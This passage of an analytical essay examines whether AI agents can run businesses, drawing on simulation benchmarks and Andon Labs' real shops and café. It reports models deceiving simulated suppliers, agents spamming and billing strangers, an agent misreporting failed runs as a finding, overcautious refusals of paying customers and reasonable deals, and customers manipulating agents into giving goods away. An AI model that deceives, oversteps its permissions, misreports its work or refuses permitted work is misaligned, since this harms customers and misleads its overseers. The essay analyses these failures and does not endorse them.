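Neither line is a forecast, because dollars in a simulation are a poor measure of ability. In a made-up example, an agent buys a snack for $1.00 and sells it for $1.50. Bargaining the supplier down to $0.75 would cut its costs by a quarter but raise its profit by half. Learning which snacks sell best on Fridays would then raise profit further. Small improvements can compound like this for a while, but the gains eventually stop because a vending machine has limited space and a supplier can't charge less than nothing. A score might also jump because a model has found a weakness in the simulation. Andon Labs found that all three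 models it tested in late September deceived suppliers, so some of the money may come from persuasion that wouldn't work on a real wholesaler.

In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) make the same complaint about the suppliers, that one played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. They built their own test, the 500-day software company with a million dollars in the bank, so that explicit rules decide almost everything in it.

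### Whether other simulations show the same rise

The rise in Vending-Bench scores would mean less if it came only from agents getting better at persuading chatbots. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a good check on this. Its agent has 100,000 yuan and a simulated year to run up to four shops on a Chinese online marketplace. The agent bargains with suppliers by message, but fixed rules decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. About a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent.

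Scores rise here too. Four successive models from Alibaba's Qwen family finished with averages of about 1,100, 47,000, 165,000 and 416,000 yuan. Fan and several colleagues work on the Qwen team, so some caution is warranted about the last and best of these results, but other companies' models also improved. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 lost money, while its successor K3 made 165,000 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol led all 18 models and turned its 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million.

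Scores on CEO-Bench have risen sharply between model generations. In the best of three runs, Claude Opus 4.7 finished with $70,620 of its original $1 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million, and Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million. The other runs often went very badly, though. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two, around day 190.

Three of these tests cover both GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can show how much the choice of simulation matters.

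| Simulation | Result reported | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Average over runs | $7,524 | $9,619 | 1.3 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Average of five runs | 702,000 yuan | 1,431,000 yuan | 2.0 |
| CEO-Bench | Best of three runs | $33,260 | $11,313,982 | 340 |

Each row compares the same two models, but the improvement is modest in the vending machine simulation, a doubling in online retail and a much larger gain in software. Which test shows the larger gain also depends on the models compared. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the Vending-Bench 2 score rose by more than a third, while the E-Commerce Bench score barely changed. All three simulations support the claim that models are getting better at running simulated businesses, but they don't show how long it will take before a model runs a real one at a competitive cost.

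### People, simple rules and models

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives rising scores a human reference point by comparing models with people who played the same simulation. The agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 products, which it picks from a catalogue of 98,843 real ones. It holds no stock. When a customer places an order, the shop pays the supplier at once but gets the customer's money later, so a popular product can drain its cash. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late, and the agent has to work out which decision caused them.

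Eight models played under two kinds of controlling software, three times each. Three people with no experience of online retail also played and finished with an average of about 217,600 yuan. The best combination of model and software, Qwen3.7-Max with a system called Hermes, averaged 59,500 yuan, or 27.3% of the human result. Three people are a small sample, but their average is a better comparison than the $63,000 because they reached it by playing.

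The software around the model made a large difference. Averaged over all eight models, Hermes, which adds tools for planning, memory and writing code, produced 53% more than a minimal alternative. In two of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used code quite heavily. At the first decision, it priced 50 possible products with one formula based on what each cost to buy. Some of the improvement in AI-run businesses may therefore come from better software around existing models.

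Simple programs with no AI in them can also outperform the models. The one in MerchantBench checks the shop daily, drops products that don't sell and fills the gaps from a market report. It made 24,500 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations of model and software. In CEO-Bench, a program with fixed prices and a few spending rules ended with $15.8 million, ahead of every model. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program in the simulation and reported the best, while each model had to learn how the market worked as it went along.

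A model has since beaten a program of this kind consistently. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put a single agent in charge of 20 vending machines in factories, offices, housing blocks and other places for 180 simulated days, with customers based on a real vending company's sales records. The machines shared a warehouse, and each visit to restock one cost 35 yuan. A rule-based program that ordered stock according to recent sales turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models never beat the program, but two of them were "Flash" models, which developers design to be cheap rather than strong.

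The simple programs' victories don't count against the production web, because a company that orders its stock by formula has automated that decision as fully as one that leaves it to a language model. Critch's companies need software that makes good decisions, but his story doesn't require a language model to make all of them. An agent that uses a formula where one works well could be a stronger competitor than one that reasons through every order. The victories do show that many models aren't yet adding much judgment of their own.

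The cost of running the model looks like less of an obstacle in these simulations than at Andon Market, where the model cost more than the shop took in. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol's assets grew by about 1,100 yuan for every dollar spent on running the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned less than half as much in total, but its assets grew by 31,000 yuan per dollar, so an owner paying to run many small shops might well prefer the weaker model.

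### What still goes wrong

Reports on newer models rarely describe failures as dramatic as the email to the FBI, but some of the 2026 agents still drift from their task in less obvious ways. In MerchantBench, they became less active over the year. Qwen3.7-Max, which did best overall, acted in 62% of its decision periods in the first quarter but only 37% in the last. The human players stayed active throughout.

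In one run, Kimi K2.6 gave up on day 104 because it had concluded that the shop couldn't recover, and it did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the game and stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days to go. It discovered the mistake only when day 285 had passed and the shop was still open.

An agent can also adopt a false belief as a strategy. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would make customers buy more of the others. In this simulation each product has its own demand, so removing one doesn't increase sales of the rest. The agent wrote the idea into its notes and kept acting on it, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Its memory worked, but the notes preserved a mistake the agent might otherwise have forgotten.

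Agents also learn little from a year in business. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. An agent that learns should pay less over time, because it knows what price the supplier has accepted before. For 16 of the 18 models, repeat orders cost more than they would have if the agent had paid its own past prices in random order. For 17 of the 18, fraudulent suppliers took a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. The agents could keep up to 20 notes outside the context window, but reading and writing them made up only about 2% of their actions.

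Some of the bankruptcies in that test seem avoidable. The marketplace holds sales revenue for nine days and then releases it to an online wallet, where it stays until the agent moves it to the bank. A shop fails if its bank account is overdrawn ten mornings in a row. Agents began the day overdrawn 177 times, and on 66 of those days they could have cleared the debt by transferring money already in the wallet.

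Better reminders would probably fix the forgotten transfer, and perhaps the wrong end date. A failure to learn from experience may be harder to fix, and it matters more for a firm that has to compete for years. In 13 of 15 AutoVend runs, assets grew less per day near the end than near the beginning. Conditions in the simulation also changed over time, so this doesn't prove the agents got worse. But a human owner would normally expect a shop to do better in its fifth month than in its first.

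## AI-run shops and a café: where the money went

Since 2025 Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of office vending machines, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Of these, only the machines in Anthropic's offices have gone on to make money. Simulated customers either buy or don't, but real ones may also ask for a discount, invent a reason for deserving it, or ask a snack shop for a block of metal.

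### A fridge in the office

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first of these shops for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, set prices, answered customers on the office Slack, and could hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour for physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

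Claudius was good at finding things. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When another suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it set up a service for that.

Claudius was bad at pricing. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted cubes too. Anthropic reports that Claudius quoted prices without research, bought a lot of cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during the month.

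Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. A few people got items for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

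Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a popular citrus fruit.

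### Checklists and a chief executive

By December 2025, when Anthropic published its report on the second phase, the business rarely had a losing week and had grown to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. It still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

In the meantime, Anthropic and Andon Labs had replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They had also given Claudius a system for keeping customer records, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could set itself reminders, and it could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still couldn't pay for goods itself, so a person saw every purchase first.

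It also got colleagues, including a second agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Many of these made a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, though this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house.

The other new colleague was an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer and approved about eight times as many. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

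Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of its AI chief executive. Its explanation is that the chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots. A human firm would have a similar problem if a manager shared the weaknesses of the person he supervised.

According to Anthropic, forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. In the first phase, it had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions made it check prices and delivery times before replying. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic adds that the research tools also helped a lot.

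Anthropic gives no comparable estimate for the newer models. The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and Anthropic doesn't separate their effects on profit. The procedures probably did much to end the sales below cost, because looking up a cost before quoting a price prevents that mistake. But a weaker model might have followed them less consistently, so the newer models may have contributed too.

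It also helped that customers were losing interest in discounts, though some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below market price.

### The newsroom machine

Anthropic's staff had lost interest in fooling Claudius, so the company gave Wall Street Journal reporters a machine on which they could try the setups from both phases. According to Slashdot, the reporters systematically manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

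So the improvement in Anthropic's offices depended at least partly on who was shopping there. Realistic quotes protect a shop from its own mistakes, but a customer can still persuade the manager that everything is free that day.

The Journal reporters' success in getting free goods is weaker evidence about ordinary trade, because Anthropic had invited them to break the system and an ordinary vending machine has no manager for customers to argue with. An operator who cared only about profit could let the agent choose the stock and prices without letting customers write to it. That would prevent much of what the reporters did, even if the model didn't improve.

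### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April 2026, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge under the name Mona. By then, according to Business Today (2026), Mona had found the coffee beans, priced the menu, hired the staff and applied for the food permits. Human staff made and served the coffee. About 30 people, some with doctorates, had answered Mona's job advertisement. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona passed over the applicants with doctorates and hired Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience of making coffee.

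Gemini was better at opening a café than at stocking one. In about two months it spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000 from customers. Landymore reports that it bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona, the Gemini agent, suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

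Two published figures for the café's losses differ widely. Petersson's 2026 conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, put the loss under Gemini at $6,000. That is the amount by which suppliers' bills exceeded sales, and it excludes fixed costs. Nextgov/FCW's reporter saw a larger figure on a screen in the café in June, which showed that 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 kronor since mid-March, a loss of almost 94%.

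The $6,000 accounts for less than a quarter of the fall in the balance shown on the screen. That balance starts a month before the café opened, and Daily Sabah reports that much of the early spending went on one-time setup costs. A human owner would also have had to pay a good part of those. The $6,000 is therefore the better measure of how badly Gemini managed the café, while the total fall is closer to what the experiment cost.

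Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 around the beginning of June, partly because customers could fool Gemini easily. In the following weeks, the café recovered a little of the $6,000. Grzelczak noticed that Mona, which had been relaxed about everything before the switch, now checked every box of stock and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns.

When the reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any. Under one model or the other, Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, door code or place to leave the boxes.

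The café was still losing money in the autumn. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November. On many days, the per-token fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the day's takings.

### Andon Market

The San Francisco shop had more money and higher rent. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive district, gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, chose the stock and set the opening hours. Luna follows events in the shop through security cameras, email and a telephone line.

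Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). In April, attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves while Luna handled hiring, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Axios compared the shop to a boutique with mediocre home decor. The stock included the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that the shop also had more candles than it needed.

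Petersson showed the shop's accounts in his talk. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, its bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. Rent caused the sharpest drop. The shop made 512 sales worth $17,194, or about $34 each. If all of that revenue went into the account, the shop spent roughly $50,000 over the period.

The model was a large expense. Three versions of Claude ran the shop in turn, first Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used $15,744 worth of tokens. That is 92 cents for every dollar the shop took in, not counting the cost of stock. At that rate, a full year of tokens would cost about $52,000, which is not obviously less than the cost of a human manager for a small shop.

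In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time, a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

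### Which losses better software can stop

Some of these losses came from missing tools, and engineers have already stopped several of them. Claudius could hardly avoid selling at a loss when it couldn't see what an item had cost. The new stock list fixed that, and payment links reduced the risk that a customer would order something and never pay. Human shopkeepers have had both tools for years. Similarly, a booking form with a field for who would open the door might have prevented the early-morning delivery in Stockholm. Most of the improvement came from better procedures, which will keep working whichever model runs the shop.

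Eagerness to please has been harder to remove. Anthropic suspects that the models make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice because they were trained as helpful assistants. Stricter instructions reduced the discounts in its offices, but newer Claude models were still easy to persuade. In Stockholm, switching from Gemini to GPT-5.5 seems to have helped more. When a customer wrote to Gemini claiming to have a 99% discount, it congratulated them and explained how to get a barista to apply it. Petersson says GPT-5.5 is much harder to manipulate.

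GPT-5.5, by contrast, may have been too cautious. An influencer offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, and the agent refused. Petersson thought the trade looked worthwhile, though nobody knows whether it would have brought in any customers. A good manager has to tell a useful exchange from a con, and a model that refuses both avoids being cheated but misses good deals.

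Gemini spent far more on supplies than the café could use. The discounts reduced the café's takings only slightly, so they also can't account for most of its loss.

Hanna Petersson attributed the café's excess stock to old orders dropping out of Gemini's context window. That explanation fits the bread and perhaps the gloves, but not the canned tomatoes, which she also put down to memory. According to the account that Willison quotes, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of them on purpose because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The spoilage was a real problem, but canned tomatoes were a bad solution because the café wanted tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A longer memory would not have prevented this mistake, and Mona would still not have known that the café had no stove.

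Luna's failure to apply its attendance policy is a clearer case of forgetting, and it shows why more storage may not be enough. The policy was in Luna's memory all along, and the agent found it as soon as someone told it to look. A simple program that counted late arrivals and sent Luna the policy after the third would have done what Andon Labs' staff did by hand. Newer models still have this problem. GPT-5.5 monitored the café's stock more closely than Gemini had, but the café still ran out of buns. Procedures look more promising, as they did in Anthropic's offices, but they haven't yet been shown to work in Luna's shop or the café.

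Judgement of demand has improved least. Claudius's failure to take up the Irn-Bru offer is a good example because eagerness to please can't explain it. Buying the cans would have pleased the customer and made a profit, but Claudius apparently didn't recognise the message as an opportunity.

A year later, GPT-5.5 made a subtler mistake. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded from the sales records that the existing hours were best because the café had sold nothing outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. A human owner would probably open early for a week to see whether people wanted coffee on their way to work.

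Andon Labs also expected its AI-run radio stations to operate as businesses. The station that Claude ran sold an advertising slot for $250 but spent its income almost as soon as it arrived, often on new songs. Petersson saw no sign of longer-term planning.

Claudius rarely had to judge demand in the office because employees told it what they wanted, such as tungsten cubes, Chocomel and branded clothes, and could often pay in advance. Luna had to guess what passers-by would buy, and chose candles and books about AI. The procedures that improved the results of Anthropic's machines ensure that requested items have sensible prices, but they are much less useful for deciding what to sell.

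### Could a person have made money there?

A better manager might not have saved either the shop or the café. Andon Market made at most about eight sales a day, or 57 a week, even if all 512 took place after Axios's report of 20 April. Suppose, with invented but modest figures, that the shop keeps half of each $34 sale after paying for the goods, and that its two full-time workers cost $20 an hour each. It then needs about 94 sales a week to cover their wages of $1,600, and more to cover the rent and the model's fees.

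Many small shops survive because the owner stands behind the counter and takes little pay. An agent has to hire people for every hour the shop is open, so a quiet boutique is an especially bad business for it. This disadvantage has nothing to do with intelligence, and it would be much smaller in a business that works mainly through a website.

The café has the same problem with cheaper goods. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts its takings in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimates 50 to 80 customers a day for that period, which works out at roughly 40 to 60 kronor per customer. If customers still spend that much, a November day with fewer than ten sales brings in less than 600 kronor, or about $60, which wouldn't cover a barista's wages for the day however good the ordering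 system was.

How much the agents are to blame for this depends on who made each decision. Andon Labs chose the expensive street and signed the lease, while Luna decided what kind of shop to open there. A more capable agent might have chosen a business that suited the premises, or realized early that none did. Neither the newer models nor the new procedures have reduced this kind of loss so far.

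Failing to attract customers is also the kind of failure least relevant to Critch's story, where AI mostly moves into companies that already have customers. An agent that took over a busy café wouldn't need to build up a new business from ten coffee sales a day. It would still need to order the right amount of bread, so forgotten orders would matter as much there as they do in Stockholm.

### Why these shops are poor experiments

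Nobody ran a comparison shop. To find out how much money Luna's decisions lost, Andon Labs would need a similar shop on a similar street, with the same $100,000 and a human manager. New cafés and boutiques often lose money in their first months under human owners too. The eggs and the tomatoes are clearly the agent's fault, but the total loss is a mixture of bad management, setup costs and bad luck, and without a comparison we can't tell how much each contributed.

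Curiosity distorted the sales. The café made about half of its sales under Gemini in the first two weeks, when newspapers were writing about it, so weekly sales must have fallen by more than half before Gemini left. Luna acknowledged the danger 13 days after the start in an archived post, *On Running a Real Business*, which says that novelty brings people in once and quality has to bring them back.

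This also makes the comparison between the two models in Stockholm unreliable. Gemini had to order bread for crowds of unpredictable size who came to see an AI-run café, and GPT-5.5 took over after the crowds had thinned. Petersson warns that the setting is too messy to show how much better GPT-5.5 is. The modest recovery after the switch could be due to the large supply of napkins Gemini left behind, a calmer café or a better model.

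Hostile customers, by contrast, make the results look worse. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that people usually try to trick each of its agents several times a day. The company considers this an advantage of placing machines in AI laboratories and technology firms, and it does help to find weaknesses. But it makes the results a misleading guide to profit, because few corner shops have customers who regularly try to deceive the manager. A company that let agents control large sums would, however, attract professional fraudsters, who are more persistent than engineers tricking an agent for fun.

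Andon Labs' main business, according to Sources, is testing models for leading AI companies before release. A failing café can be worth more to such a company than it loses, because each absurd order brings press coverage and material for new tests. This is no reason to doubt the accounts, which are unflattering and unusually detailed. But an owner who depended on the café for a living would have stepped in when the first box of eggs arrived, while Andon Labs learns more by waiting. The losses are therefore probably larger than they would be at a firm that used the same agents and wanted to make money.

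Each business has also been run only once, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". His team has tried to get around this by copying a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's whole history, and continuing the copy in simulation as many times as they like. They first used the method on a radio station where Gemini had agreed to play a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

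The same technique could show how often a given model misses a bread order or accepts a fictitious discount. It is less suited to showing whether the café would have made money under another manager, because coffee sales after the moment of copying again depend on simulated customers.

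## Companies that agents start from nothing, and why simulated profit does not carry over

Andon Labs chose an expensive street for its San Francisco shop and signed the lease, so the shop's losses are not entirely the agent's fault. In Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, which the company published on 5 December 2026, each agent thought up its own business and started it with $1,000, a website and no lease.

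### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five companies each. Faisal reports that every company had a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, an email address and a Stripe payments account. The agents could also start sub-agents to share the work. The companies opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required the agents to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours. The agents also couldn't sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. This last rule excludes much of what a language model makes most cheaply, such as a rewritten CV. It also reflects a real difficulty for AI companies, because a customer can often get the same work almost free from the model that runs the company.

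Andon Labs lists the sales and losses of all 15 companies. Adding each model's revenue to its losses gives what its companies spent.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |
| All 15 companies | 12 | $826 | $3,568 | $2,742 | $183 |

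Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything. Astra spent only $65 per company on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and filed 21 requests for human help. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

Astra won despite losing $447, including $254 on a single company, Gathered Portrait. It would have lost no money by doing nothing, so the result does not fit Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

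Neon's result is harder to explain by caution. Neon was the most independent of the three and did tasks itself that the other two passed to a person. It also spent almost as much per company as Fable did. At Fable's rate of about $156 per sale, Neon's spending would have produced nine sales instead of one.

### From an idea to four sales

Rescheck Desk, one of Fable's companies, earned back a larger share of its spending than any of the others. American builders often have to show that a planned house meets the energy code before they can get a permit, and REScheck is free government software that does the calculation. Rescheck Desk sold builders the finished report. The idea suited the rules because an agent can deliver a report within a day, and each report depends on the plans of a particular house.

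Fable advertised on Google, the source of all 12 sales in the test. It sold four energy reports for $316, an average of $79 each. The company still lost $134, so it must have spent about $450, or more than $112 per sale. Two more sales at the average price, with no extra spending, would have given it a profit of $24.

Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue of the 15 companies and also the largest loss. It took in $338 from two sales but spent about $840, most of its starting capital. Fable's other three companies took in $44 in total.

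Across all five companies, Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. Fable's eleven sales therefore came from roughly 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at the 4% rate. If those sales had the same average value and the extra orders cost nothing to fill, revenue would have been about $1,640, against spending of $1,711. The companies would still have lost about $70, not counting the cost of running the model.

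The difference between 11 sales and 26 is too large to plausibly be bad luck alone. But the 4% figure presumably comes from businesses that have had time to collect reviews and improve their advertisements, so it is a demanding standard for a website in its first three days.

### Seven agents and eleven visitors

In Bottleneck Labs' trial, published in September 2026, seven agents had fewer rules to follow and sold even less. Each ran on a different model and had 72 hours, $300 in a bank account, an unlocked Mac mini, web search, email and a Stripe account. Their only instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

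The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents' advertisements appeared 76 times, and 11 real people visited their sites. Together the seven accounts fell from $2,100 to about $1,740.

Running the models cost far more than the agents spent. Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which is more than each agent had available to invest. Andon Labs hasn't published this figure for MMM-Bench. If each of its 15 companies also cost $400 to run, the total would be about $6,000, more than twice the loss on the leaderboard. The true total could be much higher or lower, because the two tests used different models and software.

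Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Sleeping saves money while an agent waits for a reply, but these agents had hardly any customers to wait for. A human founder with three days to make money would probably have spent more of that time looking for customers. Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the agents early, after they had spammed and billed strangers.

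The business ideas were reasonable enough. Qwen 3.8 offered audits of public code, Grok rewrote CVs, and GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a web page that was failing to turn visitors into buyers. Sol sent 20 messages offering this service and got no response. Qwen's agent gave a programmer a free audit, and he recommended the service on X in return. A new seller might begin to build a reputation this way, but no paying customer followed.

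Having a finished product didn't solve the problem either. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447* describes an earlier trial in which Sol took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to make it grow. Sol made some legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of the day searching for a way to reach new users. The app gained five users and no revenue. About $100 of the $447 loss came from the money Sol had been given to spend.

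Bottleneck's agents resemble version 1d of Critch's story more closely than the shops do. In that version, programs that broker deals by email have arrangements with almost every major company by day 150. Bottleneck's seven agents sent 2,797 emails in three days, and nobody bought anything. Most of those emails went to people with no reason to trust the sender, so it isn't clear that another hundred days of the same approach would have gone better.

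### What the simulations leave out

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money nineteenfold with a simulated vending machine and fourteenfold in a simulated online shop, but it earned nothing in either of Bottleneck's trials with real money. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-6 Astra finished Andon Labs' simulated Vending-Bench 2 with 31 times its starting money, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing at five real companies.

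Most of the difference comes from having to find customers. A simulated vending machine has buyers from the first day. The agent can lose sales by charging too much or stocking the wrong things, but it never has to advertise, and it pays $2 a day for the location. Fable paid up to about $2.60 for each click on its advertisements, so one visitor may have cost more than a day's fee for the simulated location. Fewer than 2% of those clicks led to a sale.

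Simulated sales also don't depend on whether customers trust the seller. Someone who buys crisps from a machine risks very little, but a family ordering programmes for a funeral that day has to trust a website that may be less than a week old to deliver them. A refund wouldn't replace the programmes. Established sellers can reassure customers with reviews or a familiar name. New companies have neither, whoever runs them, and usually get them by serving their first customers well.

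The rules of a simulation are also fixed, and the agent's tools keep working until the end. A real company depends on other firms' services, which have their own terms, sign-up forms and limits on use. Astra got stuck on the terms of service, and Qwen's agent ran into a limit on outgoing email. Email limits exist partly to stop the kind of spam that Qwen's agent was sending, so an agent can't treat them simply as technical faults to work around.

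Feedback is much quicker in simulation. A simulated year gives an agent 365 days of sales figures to learn from, but Fable's five real companies had only 11 sales between them. If the 650 or so clicks were divided evenly, each company had about 130 and could expect about two sales. At that rate, roughly one company in nine would sell nothing by chance alone. After three days, Fable had no good way to tell whether Tacky & Bright, its only company without a sale, had been unlucky or had a bad product, price or web page.

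More feedback alone might not be enough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience. If the same is true in business, an agent whose first advertisement fails may not write a better second one.

Critch's management assistants join companies that already have customers, so in that respect they are more like an agent in a simulation than one founding a company. High scores in simulation could therefore reasonably indicate how an agent would perform inside an existing firm, as long as the work there is as well defined as running a vending machine.

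### Work without a fixed answer

Much office work isn't that well defined. Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, so the models didn't have to find customers. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

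In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper doesn't count this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

One of Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to business. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake about the Stockholm café's opening hours, taking a result of the set-up for a fact about the world. A company that reads its sales figures this way could repeat the mistake for a long time.

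A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on the staff tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. In MMM-Bench, Fable made eleven sales and Astra made none. In both tests, models with nearly equal benchmark scores did very differently at open-ended work, though two tests are too few to establish a pattern.

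Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks can mislead. Researchers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train their models for the test, and many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people. A simulated business is a clear example of a task that is easy to grade, because its score is a bank balance. The agent doesn't have to work out what a good result would look like.

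The Remote Labor Index also tests agents on work that already has a customer. Agents carry out real freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

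The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that the agents had up to 24 hours of computing time per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts as a demanding client would. About five projects in six still fell short.

So the lack of customers only partly explains the gap between simulated and real results. Agents also still struggle to do varied work to a professional standard. They would have the same problem in an established company, so it counts more heavily against an early production web than the lack of customers does. It is also where measured performance is improving fastest, with scores on the Remote Labor Index rising sixfold in nine months.

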